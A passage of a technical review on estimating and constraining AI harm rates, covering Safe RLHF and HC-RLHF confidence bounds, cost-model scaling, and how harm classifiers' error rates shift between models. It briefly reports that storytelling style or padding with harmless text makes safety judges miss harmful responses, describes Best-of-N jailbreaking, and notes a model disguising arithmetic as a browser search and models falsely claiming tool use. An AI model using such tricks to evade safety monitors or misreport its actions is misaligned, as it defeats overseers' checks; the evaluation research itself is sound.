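Constraining the plain estimate is simple. The developer chooses a limit, and the updates adjust the penalty to meet it as the model changes. Dai and colleagues compared this with seven fixed penalties from 0.01 to 100. Penalties of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 were better balanced but did worse than the adjustable penalty in GPT-4's evaluations.

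Over the three rounds, the share of responses that human labellers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Some of this improvement probably came from new training prompts, because researchers attacked the model before the second and third rounds and added the prompts that succeeded. The evaluation used prompts designed to provoke harm, so 2.45% is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

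Continual adjustment can make training unstable. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a problem in which updates to one variable increase the product xy while updates to the other decrease it. With a step size of 0.1, each pair of simultaneous updates moves the variables 0.5% further from the solution, so the distance doubles in about 140 steps. Standard guarantees for such methods cover only the average of the policies produced during training, but the developer deploys the last one. Li and colleagues correct each update with a prediction of the next one, and prove that the last policy then converges to the solution, or close to it when the policy is a neural network.

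Even when training converges, the model's estimated harm settles at the limit itself, because a positive multiplier stops changing only when the estimate equals the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for average cost. If the best multiplier is above zero, the best policy's average cost is exactly τ. A small measurement error therefore decides whether the developer's model passes.

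Suppose the limit is 20 per 100,000 and the developer tests the trained model on 100,000 fresh responses with a perfect classifier. The model passes with up to 20 flags if the rule uses the plain estimate. If the rule instead requires the exact 95% upper bound to be within the limit, the model passes with at most 12, because 12 flags give a bound of 19.4 per 100,000 and 13 give 20.7.

| True rate, per 100,000 | Chance of passing on the plain estimate | Chance of passing with the margin |
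|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.8% | 79% |
| 15 | 92% | 27% |
| 20 | 56% | 4% |
| 25 | 19% | 0.3% |

The margin nearly eliminates false passes, but it also rejects most models with a rate of 15 per 100,000, well within the limit of 20. The problem is worse when there are many harm types. If a model's rate is 10 for each of 20 harm types and the tests are independent, it passes all 20 about 97% of the time on the plain estimates and less than 1% of the time with the margin. More data reduces the problem. With a million responses, a model with a rate of 15 passes a single test with the margin 98% of the time.

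### HC-RLHF and its held-out test

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a margin of this kind to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, first splits the prompts into a training set and a held-out safety set. It then trains the policy to maximise reward under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

average cost + K × (standard deviation of the cost) ≤ τ

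K combines four times the margin of a t-test on one training batch with twice the margin of a t-test on the safety set. With 128 responses in a batch, 4,000 in the safety set and 90% confidence, K is about 0.5. If the costs have a standard deviation of 10, the average in training must be 5 below the limit. The multipliers add caution because checking the policy many times on the same prompts during training makes the policy look safer than it is.

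The trained model then answers the held-out prompts, and the developer computes an upper confidence bound on its average cost:

U = C̄ + t × s/√m

Here C̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the m held-out costs, and t comes from Student's t distribution (1.28 for 4,000 responses and 90% confidence). If U is at or below τ, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model. In the example, the average needs to be only 0.2 below the limit to pass, so a model that met the training constraint will nearly always pass. The published algorithm compares U with 0 instead of τ, which is correct only when the limit is zero and is too lenient for the negative limits that the method allows.

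The procedure is guaranteed, with probability at least 1 − δ, to return either a model whose true average cost is at most τ or no model. Chittepu and colleagues used δ = 0.1. The proof requires independent held-out responses, a normally distributed sample mean, and deployment prompts from the same distribution as the test prompts. The guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, not to true harm.

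Testing at 90% confidence does not mean that 90% of the models that pass are safe. If every candidate's average harm were just above the limit, about 10% would pass, and all of those would exceed the limit. The guarantee also covers only one test. A developer who tested ten such candidates on fresh prompts would have a 65% chance of accepting at least one. Testing each at 99% confidence would reduce that to 10% or less.

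### The experiments on small models

Chittepu and colleagues tested HC-RLHF on the open models Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. To check the guarantee, they ran the procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with a limit of zero and 1,000 resampled training examples per run. All 30 resulting models passed the held-out test and met the limit on a large separate dataset.

Zero failures in 30 independent runs would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just enough to support the promised 10%. But the runs weren't fully independent, because they resampled the same data. The held-out test also never rejected a model, so the experiment is evidence that the pessimistic training worked, but not that the test would catch an unsafe model.

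In another experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B once at each of five limits, using 72,000 training examples and 4,000 held-out ones. Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF both met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met limits of −9 and −12. The simplest explanation is that HC-RLHF trained toward a lower target. Safe RLHF might have done equally well with a stricter limit, but they did not report that comparison.

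They also asked GPT-4o mini to compare responses to 100 unseen prompts. HC-RLHF won more comparisons than Safe RLHF on both models for which they reported results:

| Model | Harmlessness: wins, ties, losses | Helpfulness: wins, ties, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46, 25, 29 | 55, 15, 30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49, 18, 33 | 57, 14, 29 |

In a sign test that leaves out ties, the differences in helpfulness are statistically significant at the 5% level, but those in harmlessness are not. The gain in helpfulness is surprising because a stricter constraint can't raise the highest reward a policy could achieve. The gain must therefore come from another effect on training, or from a difference in how the reward model and GPT-4o mini measure helpfulness.

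### Which bound to use for rare flags

The t-test is a reasonable choice for the average of 4,000 real-valued costs, but for rare flags it has the same fault as the textbook interval. If no responses are flagged, its upper bound is zero, so the model passes any limit above zero. The exact 95% upper bound when none of 10,000 responses is flagged is about 3 in 10,000.

Suppose the limit is 10 per 100,000 and the developer tests 10,000 responses. A single flag gives a t-based 95% bound of 26 per 100,000, so the model passes only if it has no flags. A model with a rate just above the limit has a 37% chance of passing, more than seven times the intended 5%. With the exact bound, no model could pass this test, because by the 3/n rule a model needs about 30,000 responses without a flag to meet the limit.

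Replacing the t-test with a bootstrap, which resamples the observed data many times, doesn't help. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals also perform poorly in small evaluations, and if all 10,000 observations are zero, every resample will be all zeros too.

Chittepu and colleagues suggest Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative. It needs no assumption of normality, only that every cost lies between two known values a and b:

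U = C̄ + (b − a) √( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

For flags, b − a is 1. With 10,000 responses and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality adds about 1,200 per 100,000 to the estimate, whatever the number of flags. Showing that a rate is below 10 per 100,000 would take about 150 million responses without a flag. The margin is valid but far too wide here because it allows for the largest variance possible for values between a and b, and the variance of a rare yes-or-no event is much smaller. The exact bound is the better choice for a limit on a harm rate.

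### What a cost of zero means

A limit on average cost also needs a meaningful scale. A cost model trained only on comparisons doesn't have one, because its training depends only on the difference between two responses' costs. Adding 100 to every cost would leave all the comparisons unchanged, but a language model that had met a limit of zero could then exceed it.

Dai and colleagues used safety labels to set the zero point of the cost. Crowdworkers marked each response as harmful or harmless, and an extra term in the training loss pushed the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below. The resulting boundary was only approximate, as the sign of the cost agreed with the label for 96% of test responses in the first round and about 85% in each of the next two.

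HC-RLHF leaves out the extra term and trains its cost model only on comparisons, so its limit of zero has no fixed relation to the boundary between harmful and harmless responses. The guarantee still holds for the average score, but a reader can't tell from the score alone how much harm the limit allows.

A limit relative to another model avoids part of this problem, because adding the same constant to every cost doesn't change the difference between the two models' averages. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used such a limit in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. Their starting model had an average cost of about zero, and they required an improvement of 10 points. This is a meaningful requirement, but a model can be much better than a bad starting point and still be unsafe. The cost model rated only 55% of the starting model's responses as harmless.

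In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) dropped comparisons and trained their cost model only on responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The model gives each response a score between 0 and 1. They argue that comparisons can outweigh safety labels, since k responses have k labels but k(k − 1)/2 possible comparisons. This count overstates the imbalance in Safe RLHF, because Dai and colleagues' published loss includes two safety labels for every comparison.

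Pandit and colleagues' evidence from actual responses is more persuasive. The Safe RLHF model answered 1,000 prompts, and human reviewers confirmed that at least 714 of the answers were safe, but the Safe RLHF cost model classified only 94 as safe. The prompts came from a test set that Pandit and colleagues had built, which may have favoured their cost model. The Safe RLHF cost model also did far worse than theirs on XSTest, a separate benchmark of harmless prompts that sound dangerous and harmful prompts that resemble them.

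### Average cost or harm rate

Averaging real-valued costs lets very harmless responses offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though half its responses are harmful.

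With these two costs, a model could give harmful responses up to two thirds of the time and still meet the limit. If its harmless responses were even more cautious, with a cost of −20, it could give harmful ones 80% of the time. A harm rate doesn't allow this, because each harmless response counts as zero and can't cancel a harmful one.

Peng and colleagues also showed the effect in training. They started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were harmful. Training under the average-cost constraint didn't make it safer. They then replaced each cost C with max(C, 0), so that only harmful responses counted, and the number of harmful responses fell.

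The formal goal is that no response should ever have a positive cost C. A language model can't achieve this, because it gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability. The multiplier would keep rising as long as training found harmful responses. A small positive limit on the average of max(C, 0) is more realistic. This average works like the severity-weighted harm rate described earlier, with the cost model supplying the weights.

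The main advantage of real-valued costs is that every response provides information, which matters when training has to adjust after a small batch. In the HC-RLHF experiments, four processors each kept the 256 most recent costs, or 1,024 in total. If the harm rate is 20 per 100,000, a sample of that size contains no harmful responses 81% of the time. When it contains one, the estimated rate jumps to 98 per 100,000, so a multiplier based on such estimates would mostly reflect noise.

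A developer can therefore sensibly use real-valued costs for training and a harm rate for the final test. The final test can use a much larger sample, and people outside the project can understand a harm rate. The HC-RLHF results illustrate why an average cost isn't enough for the final test. The cost model itself classified 1% to 3% of the trained models' responses as harmful.

### Later methods

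Pandit and colleagues also replaced the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit:

maximise E[ R ] − λ × max( 0, E[ C ] − τ )

They prove that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, keeping the excess below 10 per 100,000 would require λ = 10,000. In practice, they chose a moderate λ by experiment. The word "certifiable" in the title refers to this theorem about the ideal solution, not to a statistical test of the trained model. The penalty depends on the average harm, so it doesn't limit the harm of each response.

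People compared the two models' answers to 1,172 prompts, some of which were attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. They judged the new model's answer less harmful 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times, with 40 ties. The two systems used different cost models as well as different penalties, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed penalty.

The method in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, called RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs. It arranges each model's costs from lowest to highest, compares them at each position with the starting model's, and adds up the improvements:

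∫ w(q) × max( 0, Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q) ) dq ≥ κ

Here Q(q) is the cost that a share q of responses don't exceed, w(q) is the weight given to Q(q), and κ is the required improvement. If all the weight is on the worst 10% of responses, improvements in the other 90% don't help meet the constraint.

The constraint counts improvements but doesn't subtract deteriorations. Suppose costs fall by 20 at every position in the lower 90% and rise by 50 in the worst 10%. With equal weights, the total improvement is 18, which satisfies the constraint at the κ of 10 used in the experiments, even though the most harmful responses have become much worse. The constraint therefore guarantees a lower weighted cost only if the new model is no worse than the starting model at any position that carries weight. Chittepu and colleagues report that such deteriorations usually shrink towards zero during training.

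Experiments with Qwen2.5-3B suggest that the choice of weights matters. The cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, compared with 97% of RAD's when all the weight was on the worst responses and 92% when the weights were equal. On HarmBench, a separate set of prompts designed to provoke harm, GPT-4o mini rated the 97% version of RAD above Safe RLHF in 29% of comparisons and below it in 25%. That difference is small compared with the variation between training runs. RAD also has no confidence bound.

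A single constraint can also cover several harms. *MultiRisk* (2025) sets separate limits on two safety scores and a measure of uncertainty. One of the safety scores averages the probabilities of violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm from Llama Guard, an open harm classifier. As with a single limit on total harm, a fall in one type can offset a rise in another, so the average may not reveal the rise.

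In the 2026 paper on Lagrangian reward augmentation, Chittepu and colleagues avoid retraining the model. They estimate one multiplier, λ, from a small set of prompts and use it to choose among several of the model's responses by the score R − λC. Average cost under the ideal policy never rises as λ increases, so a binary search can find the λ that meets the limit. This makes the limit easy to change, but the method still aims for an average cost equal to τ, with no margin for sampling error.

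HC-RLHF tests only the finished model, although people giving feedback may already have seen harmful responses from earlier versions. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the guarantee to the training process. It requires every policy used in training, including the slightly altered ones tried only to collect feedback, to meet all the harm limits with high probability.

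## Do classifier errors stay stable when the model changes?

Evaluators assume that a classifier makes the same errors on two models when they compare the models' flag rates, or when they correct a new model's flag rate with error rates measured on an old one. In the running example, the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.9995, and 20 in 100,000 responses are harmful. Suppose the evaluator measured those error rates on the old model and uses them to correct the new model's flag rate. The table gives the results per 100,000 responses.

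| New model | True harm rate | Flag rate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the old one | 20 | 66 | 20 |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.56 | 20 | 61 | 14 |
| Specificity falls to 0.9993 | 20 | 86 | 45 |
| Specificity rises to 0.9997, harm rises by half | 30 | 54 | 5 |

In the last row, the new model does more harm than the old one but looks much safer, because the classifier wrongly flags 30 harmless responses instead of 50. A model that wrote about violence in drier language might cause a drop of that size.

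### The warning from toxicity scoring

Researchers encountered this problem when they began to measure toxicity (rude or disrespectful language) in text written by models. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages for language models to continue. They scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1 with the Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites.

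Three of the researchers also rated 100 web texts and 100 GPT-2 texts. Their ratings agreed with Perspective's on 88% of the web texts and 80% of the GPT-2 texts, and their correlation with its scores was 0.83 for the web texts and 0.65 for the GPT-2 texts. With samples this small, the fall in agreement could be due to chance, but the fall in correlation is larger than chance would usually produce.

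Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, examined what happens to toxicity scores after developers make a model less toxic. They removed toxic documents from the training data, discarded outputs that a separate classifier rated as toxic, and steered the model's internal state away from toxic text. For 87% of toxic prompts, at least one of the original model's 25 continuations had a toxicity score above 0.5. The best combinations of methods reduced that to 8%.

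Human raters confirmed that the models had improved, and their average toxicity ratings fell roughly in line with the automatic scores. But the highest automatic scores became much less reliable. After strong detoxification, most continuations that Perspective rated as likely toxic were false positives.

This doesn't prove that Perspective's error rates had changed, because precision falls whenever harm becomes rarer. The content of the false positives is better evidence of instability. Among high-scoring texts from the model with the most strictly filtered training data, 30.2% contained the word "gay", and Welbl and colleagues found that mentions of identity were disproportionately common among the false positives. Perspective also scored continuations of tweets in African-American English higher than continuations of tweets in White-aligned English, although raters found the two sets similarly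 toxic. A new model could therefore score worse just because it wrote about different people or in a different dialect. The length limit could also matter, since cutting texts off after 20 tokens sometimes truncated a harmless word to "ass".

*Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) introduced a benchmark that exposed further weaknesses in Perspective across several kinds of toxic language. *aiXamine* (2025), a collection of automated safety tests, still used Perspective to score continuations of the 2020 prompts.

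### One classifier, several models

Harm classifiers based on language models also perform unevenly across the models they check. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested several such classifiers on responses from ten models. Llama Guard 3's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, was 91% on responses from Starling but only 60% on those from Llama 2. Most of the other classifiers also did worst on Llama 2.

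The F1 score has the same weakness as precision, because it depends on how common harm is. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 has an F1 score of 84% if half the responses are harmful and 59% if a tenth are. So Llama 2 may simply have given fewer harmful answers than the other models.

A cleaner test compares the classifier's verdicts on responses from different models that people have given the same label. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) reports that, among riddle answers that people had rejected, the share that LLM judges accepted varied with the model that wrote the answers. Judging riddle answers is very different from judging harassment or self-harm advice, but the result shows that a judge's error rates can depend on which model's responses it is judging.

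A judge may also be more lenient towards its own model family. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested whether models avoided overcommitting when they lacked the facts to answer a medical question. GPT-5.5 ranked second when the judge was a model from its own developer, but near the bottom when the judges were from other companies. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) found a similar preference, but it disappeared when the analysis controlled for the type of error in each case. Judges detect some types of error more easily than others, so differences in the errors models make can look like favouritism.

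For deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to judge four models from its own family, and its errors may or may not have been stable across them. If the judge was equally lenient with all four, each rate would be too low, but comparisons between the models would still be sound. The comparisons would be less accurate if later models resembled GPT-5 less and the judge was stricter with them.

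### Changes of style

A new model often differs from the old one in style, and style alone can change a judge's error rates. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite each of 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. A human annotator who read the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels agreed with at least 99% of those labels, so the rewriting barely changed how harmful the responses were.

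The story version had the largest effect on the four judges they tested:

| Judge | Harmful responses missed, original | Harmful responses missed, story | Harmless responses flagged, original | Harmless responses flagged, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

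Three of the judges flagged fewer responses, both harmful and harmless, while LLaMA Guard 3 flagged slightly more. Bullet points had little effect on any of them. With storytelling, the HarmBench judge went from catching 88% of harmful responses to catching 64%. If that judge raised no false flags, a model that switched to storytelling would appear to cause 27% less harm even if its actual rate of harm stayed the same.

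Response length can also affect a classifier's errors. When Eiras and colleagues added harmless text to the end of each response, the HarmBench judge's miss rate rose from 12% to as much as 94%, depending on how much they added. They did this to simulate an attack on the judge, but a wordier model might dilute harmful content in the same way. When they placed harmless answers both before and after each response, WildGuard missed every harmful response, although it had been the most accurate judge on the original responses.

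These are large effects in a small sample. WildGuard's rise from 2% to 12% means it missed six responses instead of one. The sample is also much too small to show whether specificity is stable enough for rare harms. One false flag among 50 harmless responses is a rate of 2,000 per 100,000. In the earlier example, a change of 20 per 100,000 more than doubled the corrected estimate.

### Human labels for four models and five attacks

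*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has much more human data. Its team sent 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set to four open models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen 3 32B). They used five attack methods, ranging from simply making the request to Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of it. The StrongREJECT judge scored all the responses, and people then labelled 6,642 of the responses it had flagged.

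The human labellers considered 1,437 of these responses harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper gives the shares as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but these counts give the reverse. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports fewer responses at each step up the five-point harm scale. Nearly four out of five of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample were therefore false.

The team then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, choosing equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and attack. Guessing would be right half the time. Average accuracy was only slightly better than that, and it varied along every dimension the team examined:

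- **Model:** Responses from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge. On plain requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B.
- **Attack:** For Llama 3.1 8B, the team measured how well the scores of a judge called JailJudge separated harmful from harmless responses, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so moving the threshold for a flag would not have helped much.
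- **Harm type:** Accuracy differed between categories such as cybercrime and misinformation. It also differed between individual requests, and keeping only the 41 that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%.

The gap between 45% and 58% is less certain than it looks. With about 137 responses, the average for a combination of model and attack, the gap would be only about two standard errors. The paper also picked it out from many possible comparisons.

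The results are also limited because people labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. The labels therefore can't be used to measure the harm that StrongREJECT missed. The selection also removed most of the easy cases, such as plain refusals, so a judge's accuracy on the labelled responses can be much lower than its accuracy on all responses. For example, if StrongREJECT flags 5% of responses, a judge that is right on 57% of those and on all the others has an overall accuracy of 98%. The judges' definitions of harm may also have differed from that of the labellers, who counted partial compliance as harmful even if the instructions would not have worked.

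Difficult cases still matter for estimating harm rates, because they produce many of the false flags. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the team multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision for that attack. A similar difference in precision between two models could reverse their ranking. But ordinary users rarely send prompts designed to break a model's safeguards, so these error rates can't be applied directly to logged traffic.

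### Harm types and disagreement between judges

A judge that works well for one harm type may be almost useless for another. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six LLM judges the same responses from GPT-4o mini. One group of 300 responses dealt with automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, and another group of 56 dealt with violence, crime and similar subjects.

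Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between judges, and is 1 when they agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. When the judges rated whether English responses were safe, alpha was 0.60 in the violence group and −0.04 in the advice group. The judges still gave matching verdicts 74% of the time in the advice group, because most of them marked nearly everything as safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the same responses as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice.

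Some judges also changed their verdicts when only the wording of a response changed. The researchers paraphrased the advice responses in ten ways, for example by making them more formal or moving the conclusion to the end. Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts matched across versions 78% of the time, compared with at least 97% for four of the other judges. But a consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate, since one that labels every response safe would be perfectly consistent. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right, and only one model wrote the responses, so it can't show whether errors change between models.

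Other comparisons with human labels show similar differences. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) covers faults in responses rather than harms. Its judges had F1 scores of 90% to 95% for detecting leaked reasoning but only 42% to 65% for reasoning done for show. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which covers human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses, while ChatGPT did the opposite.

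Because a judge classifies some kinds of response more accurately than others, a change in the mix of harmful responses can alter its sensitivity, and a change in the mix of harmless ones can alter its specificity. Suppose a harassment judge catches 95% of crude insults and 40% of veiled threats. If insults make up 80% of the old model's harassment, the judge's sensitivity is 0.84. If training removes most of the insults, leaving them as 30% of the new model's harassment, sensitivity falls to 0.57. The drop in the flag rate then exaggerates the model's improvement. Treating insults and threats as separate harm types would solve this problem, but each type would need its own labels.

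### Reusing one calibration set

Errors that affect every model equally distort comparisons less than errors that fall more heavily on one model. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) flipped judges' labels at random in 1,000 simulations, with error rates based on the disagreements observed between judges. The models' ranking changed little, with average rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.98. But random flips don't reproduce uneven errors, and the paper acknowledges that the test can't rule out systematic bias.

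Fiedler analyses what happens when a judge's errors do depend on the model. Suppose the evaluator measures sensitivity and specificity on model B and uses them to correct the flag rates of both A and B. In terms of harm rates, the estimate for A has a bias of

bias = [ H_A (J_A − J_B) − (Sp_A − Sp_B) ] / J_B

where J is Youden's J and Sp is specificity. The division by J_B means that a weak judge magnifies any mismatch. If the term in brackets is 0.01, the bias is 0.0125 when J_B is 0.8 and 0.1 when J_B is 0.1. The estimate for B doesn't have this bias, so all of it enters the comparison. When it is larger than the true difference and has the opposite sign, the wrong model looks better.

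Shared calibration can't correct a ranking that the raw flags got wrong. Subtracting one corrected estimate from the other cancels the specificity and leaves

Ĥ_A − Ĥ_B = (F_A − F_B) / J

When J is positive, this has the same sign as the difference between the flag rates. Switching to PPI++ doesn't help either. Fiedler shows that PPI++ is unbiased with one model's calibration set only if its weight is 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

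Fiedler's case study, which includes the biology test mentioned earlier, uses exam answers rather than harms. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two LLM judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy in biology minus Qwen 2.5's.

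| Estimate | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.048 |
| Raw verdicts | −0.127 | −0.115 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −0.330 | −0.218 |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | +0.149 | +0.137 |

Gemma 3 was the more accurate model, but the judges' raw verdicts put Qwen ahead, and the shared correction made the error worse. The 95% intervals for both shared estimates lay entirely below zero. The judges had much lower J values for Gemma 3's answers (0.09 and 0.18) than for Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53). Most of the gap came from sensitivity, with Mistral Large accepting 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma 3's.

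Calibrating PPI++ on each model gave a difference with the right sign but overstated it by about 0.1. The Rogan–Gladen estimator with separate calibration sets gave intervals more than 0.9 wide, too wide to be useful.

In mathematics, the judges seemed more reliable. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.40 for Gemma 3 and 0.52 for Qwen, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. But shared calibration put Gemma 3 behind Qwen by 0.089, with an interval that excluded zero, when the true difference was +0.003. The lack of a significant difference in J is therefore not enough to justify sharing a calibration set.

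Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in J as a warning sign. This makes sense when about three quarters of the answers are correct, as in the exams, but for rare harms the difference in J is as poor a guide as J itself. An evaluator who looked only at J would miss the larger of the two errors in the table at the start of this section. The fall in specificity shifts the estimate by 25 per 100,000 but changes J by only 0.0002, whereas the fall in sensitivity shifts the estimate by 6 per 100,000 and changes J by 0.24.

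### Rule-based audits

A fixed rule avoids some of these problems. It always classifies the same text the same way, costs almost nothing to run, and lets anyone check why a text was flagged. LLM judges sometimes reach different verdicts on the same text. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, repeated judgements of the same case agreed 93.4% of the time.

But a repeatable rule's error rates can still change from model to model. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) used eight text patterns to identify refusals, such as a response that begins with "I cannot" or contains the words "language model". The researchers checked 200 responses by hand and found that the patterns caught every refusal and nothing else. This was good evidence that the rule worked for the ChatGPT of early 2023. A later model might refuse with "That's something I'd rather not help with", and the rule would count the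 refusal as an answer. It would also flag as a refusal a helpful explanation of how a language model works.

Rules that search for particular words have the same limitation. Gehman and colleagues prevented GPT-2 from writing any word on a list of profanities and slurs. With non-toxic prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scored as toxic fell only from 48% to 43%. Most of what Perspective scored as toxic evidently didn't depend on the listed words, so an audit that searched for them would have missed it. Such an audit would also flag harmless uses, such as a response that quotes a slur to explain why it is offensive.

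Rules can also fail because of formatting. Fiedler used two text patterns to find the final answer in each response and excluded responses that matched neither. Of 1,351 mathematics questions, 61 dropped out because neither model had produced a usable answer in five attempts, while no biology questions did. If a safety audit counted responses that matched no pattern as harmless, a change in formatting could look like a fall in harm.

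Tool logs are a stronger basis for a rule because they record what happened, however the model describes it. If a response says the model searched the web and the log contains no search, the claim is false. But a program still has to recognise the claim, and it may miss a phrase like "I checked the latest prices". Even when the log confirms that a tool ran, it may not show whether the response reported the result honestly.

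A rule can miss behaviour that its writers didn't foresee. Williams and colleagues describe calculator hacking, in which the model uses the browser to do arithmetic disguised as a search, as new in GPT-5.1. A rule that only checked whether the model had used the browser would have missed every case. Once people know about the behaviour, they can write a rule that checks what the model typed into the browser. That rule may be more reliable than an LLM judge, but it would still need testing on each new model.

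### What labels would settle the question

None of these studies measures a classifier's errors on ordinary traffic for several models, with enough human labels for each harm type. A developer with access to logs could do this by sampling new responses from each model to the same logged prompts. People would then label the responses without seeing the classifier's output or knowing which model wrote each one.

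Checking for a change in false flags requires fairly little human review. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 0.9995 to 0.9993, the developer needs about 235,000 responses from each model, but people need to read only the ones the classifier flags. In the running example, that is about 155 responses from the old model and 200 from the new one. If the developer then counts only the flags that people confirm, the comparison no longer depends on specificity staying the same.

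Missed harm takes much more work to check. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.56, reviewers need about 55 harmful responses per model, which they must find without the classifier's help. At a harm rate of 20 per 100,000, that means reading about 275,000 randomly chosen responses from each model. Reviewers could check for several harm types in one reading, but few developers are likely to pay for this before every release.

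A clinical study suggests a cheaper way to measure a judge's sensitivity. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), an LLM judge called 44% of the responses in a 120-item validation set unsafe, while the majority of the human reviewers called only 6.7% unsafe. That left too few unsafe responses to measure the judge's sensitivity, so the researchers assembled another 72 responses in which they expected more unsafe answers. They chose these by the information in the case and the wording of the prompt, without using the judge's verdict, to avoid favouring responses that the judge would catch.

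When one reviewer whose ratings diverged from the others was excluded, the judge caught all seven responses that the clinicians considered unsafe. The exact 95% interval for its sensitivity is 59% to 100%, so even this set was too small to rule out a high miss rate. A developer could apply the same design to logged prompts, using the uneven sampling and reweighting described earlier to estimate the judge's sensitivity on ordinary traffic. If one in 100 responses to the risky prompts were harmful, people would need to read about 5,500 responses, instead of 275,000, to find 55 harmful ones.

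Labelling only the responses on which several judges disagree would take even less human work. *CulturalRiddles* estimates that native speakers would then need to review only 100 to 115 answers for a new leading model. But judges often make the same mistakes. In the results reported in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when all the other judges were wrong about a response, the remaining judge was right only 17% to 30% of the time. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, clinicians disagreed with about a quarter of the verdicts on which all the LLM judges agreed. People therefore also need to label a random sample of the responses on which the judges agree, including those that every judge calls harmless.

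## Do logged conversations represent future use?

A replay measures how the new model responds to prompts people sent to an old one. Even with a perfect classifier, the measured harm rate can differ from the rate after release for four reasons. People may send the new model different prompts. The replay may run the model in a different technical environment, for example with tools that behave differently. Users may react to the new model's replies in ways that change the rest of the conversation. And the logs may leave out some of the traffic the new model will serve.

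### Separating the prompts from the environment

Williams and colleagues measured how much of their forecast error came from the prompts and how much from the environment. Write r(X → Y) for the flag rate when model X answers prefixes from model Y's logs, and r(X) for X's flag rate in real use. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was r(5.4 → 5.2). Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the team also replayed it on its own prefixes, which gives r(5.4 → 5.4). That replay uses the right prompts, so apart from sampling noise it can differ from real use only because of the environment. The two replays share a model and an environment, so they can differ from each other only because of the prefixes. The error of the forecast is the product of the two effects:

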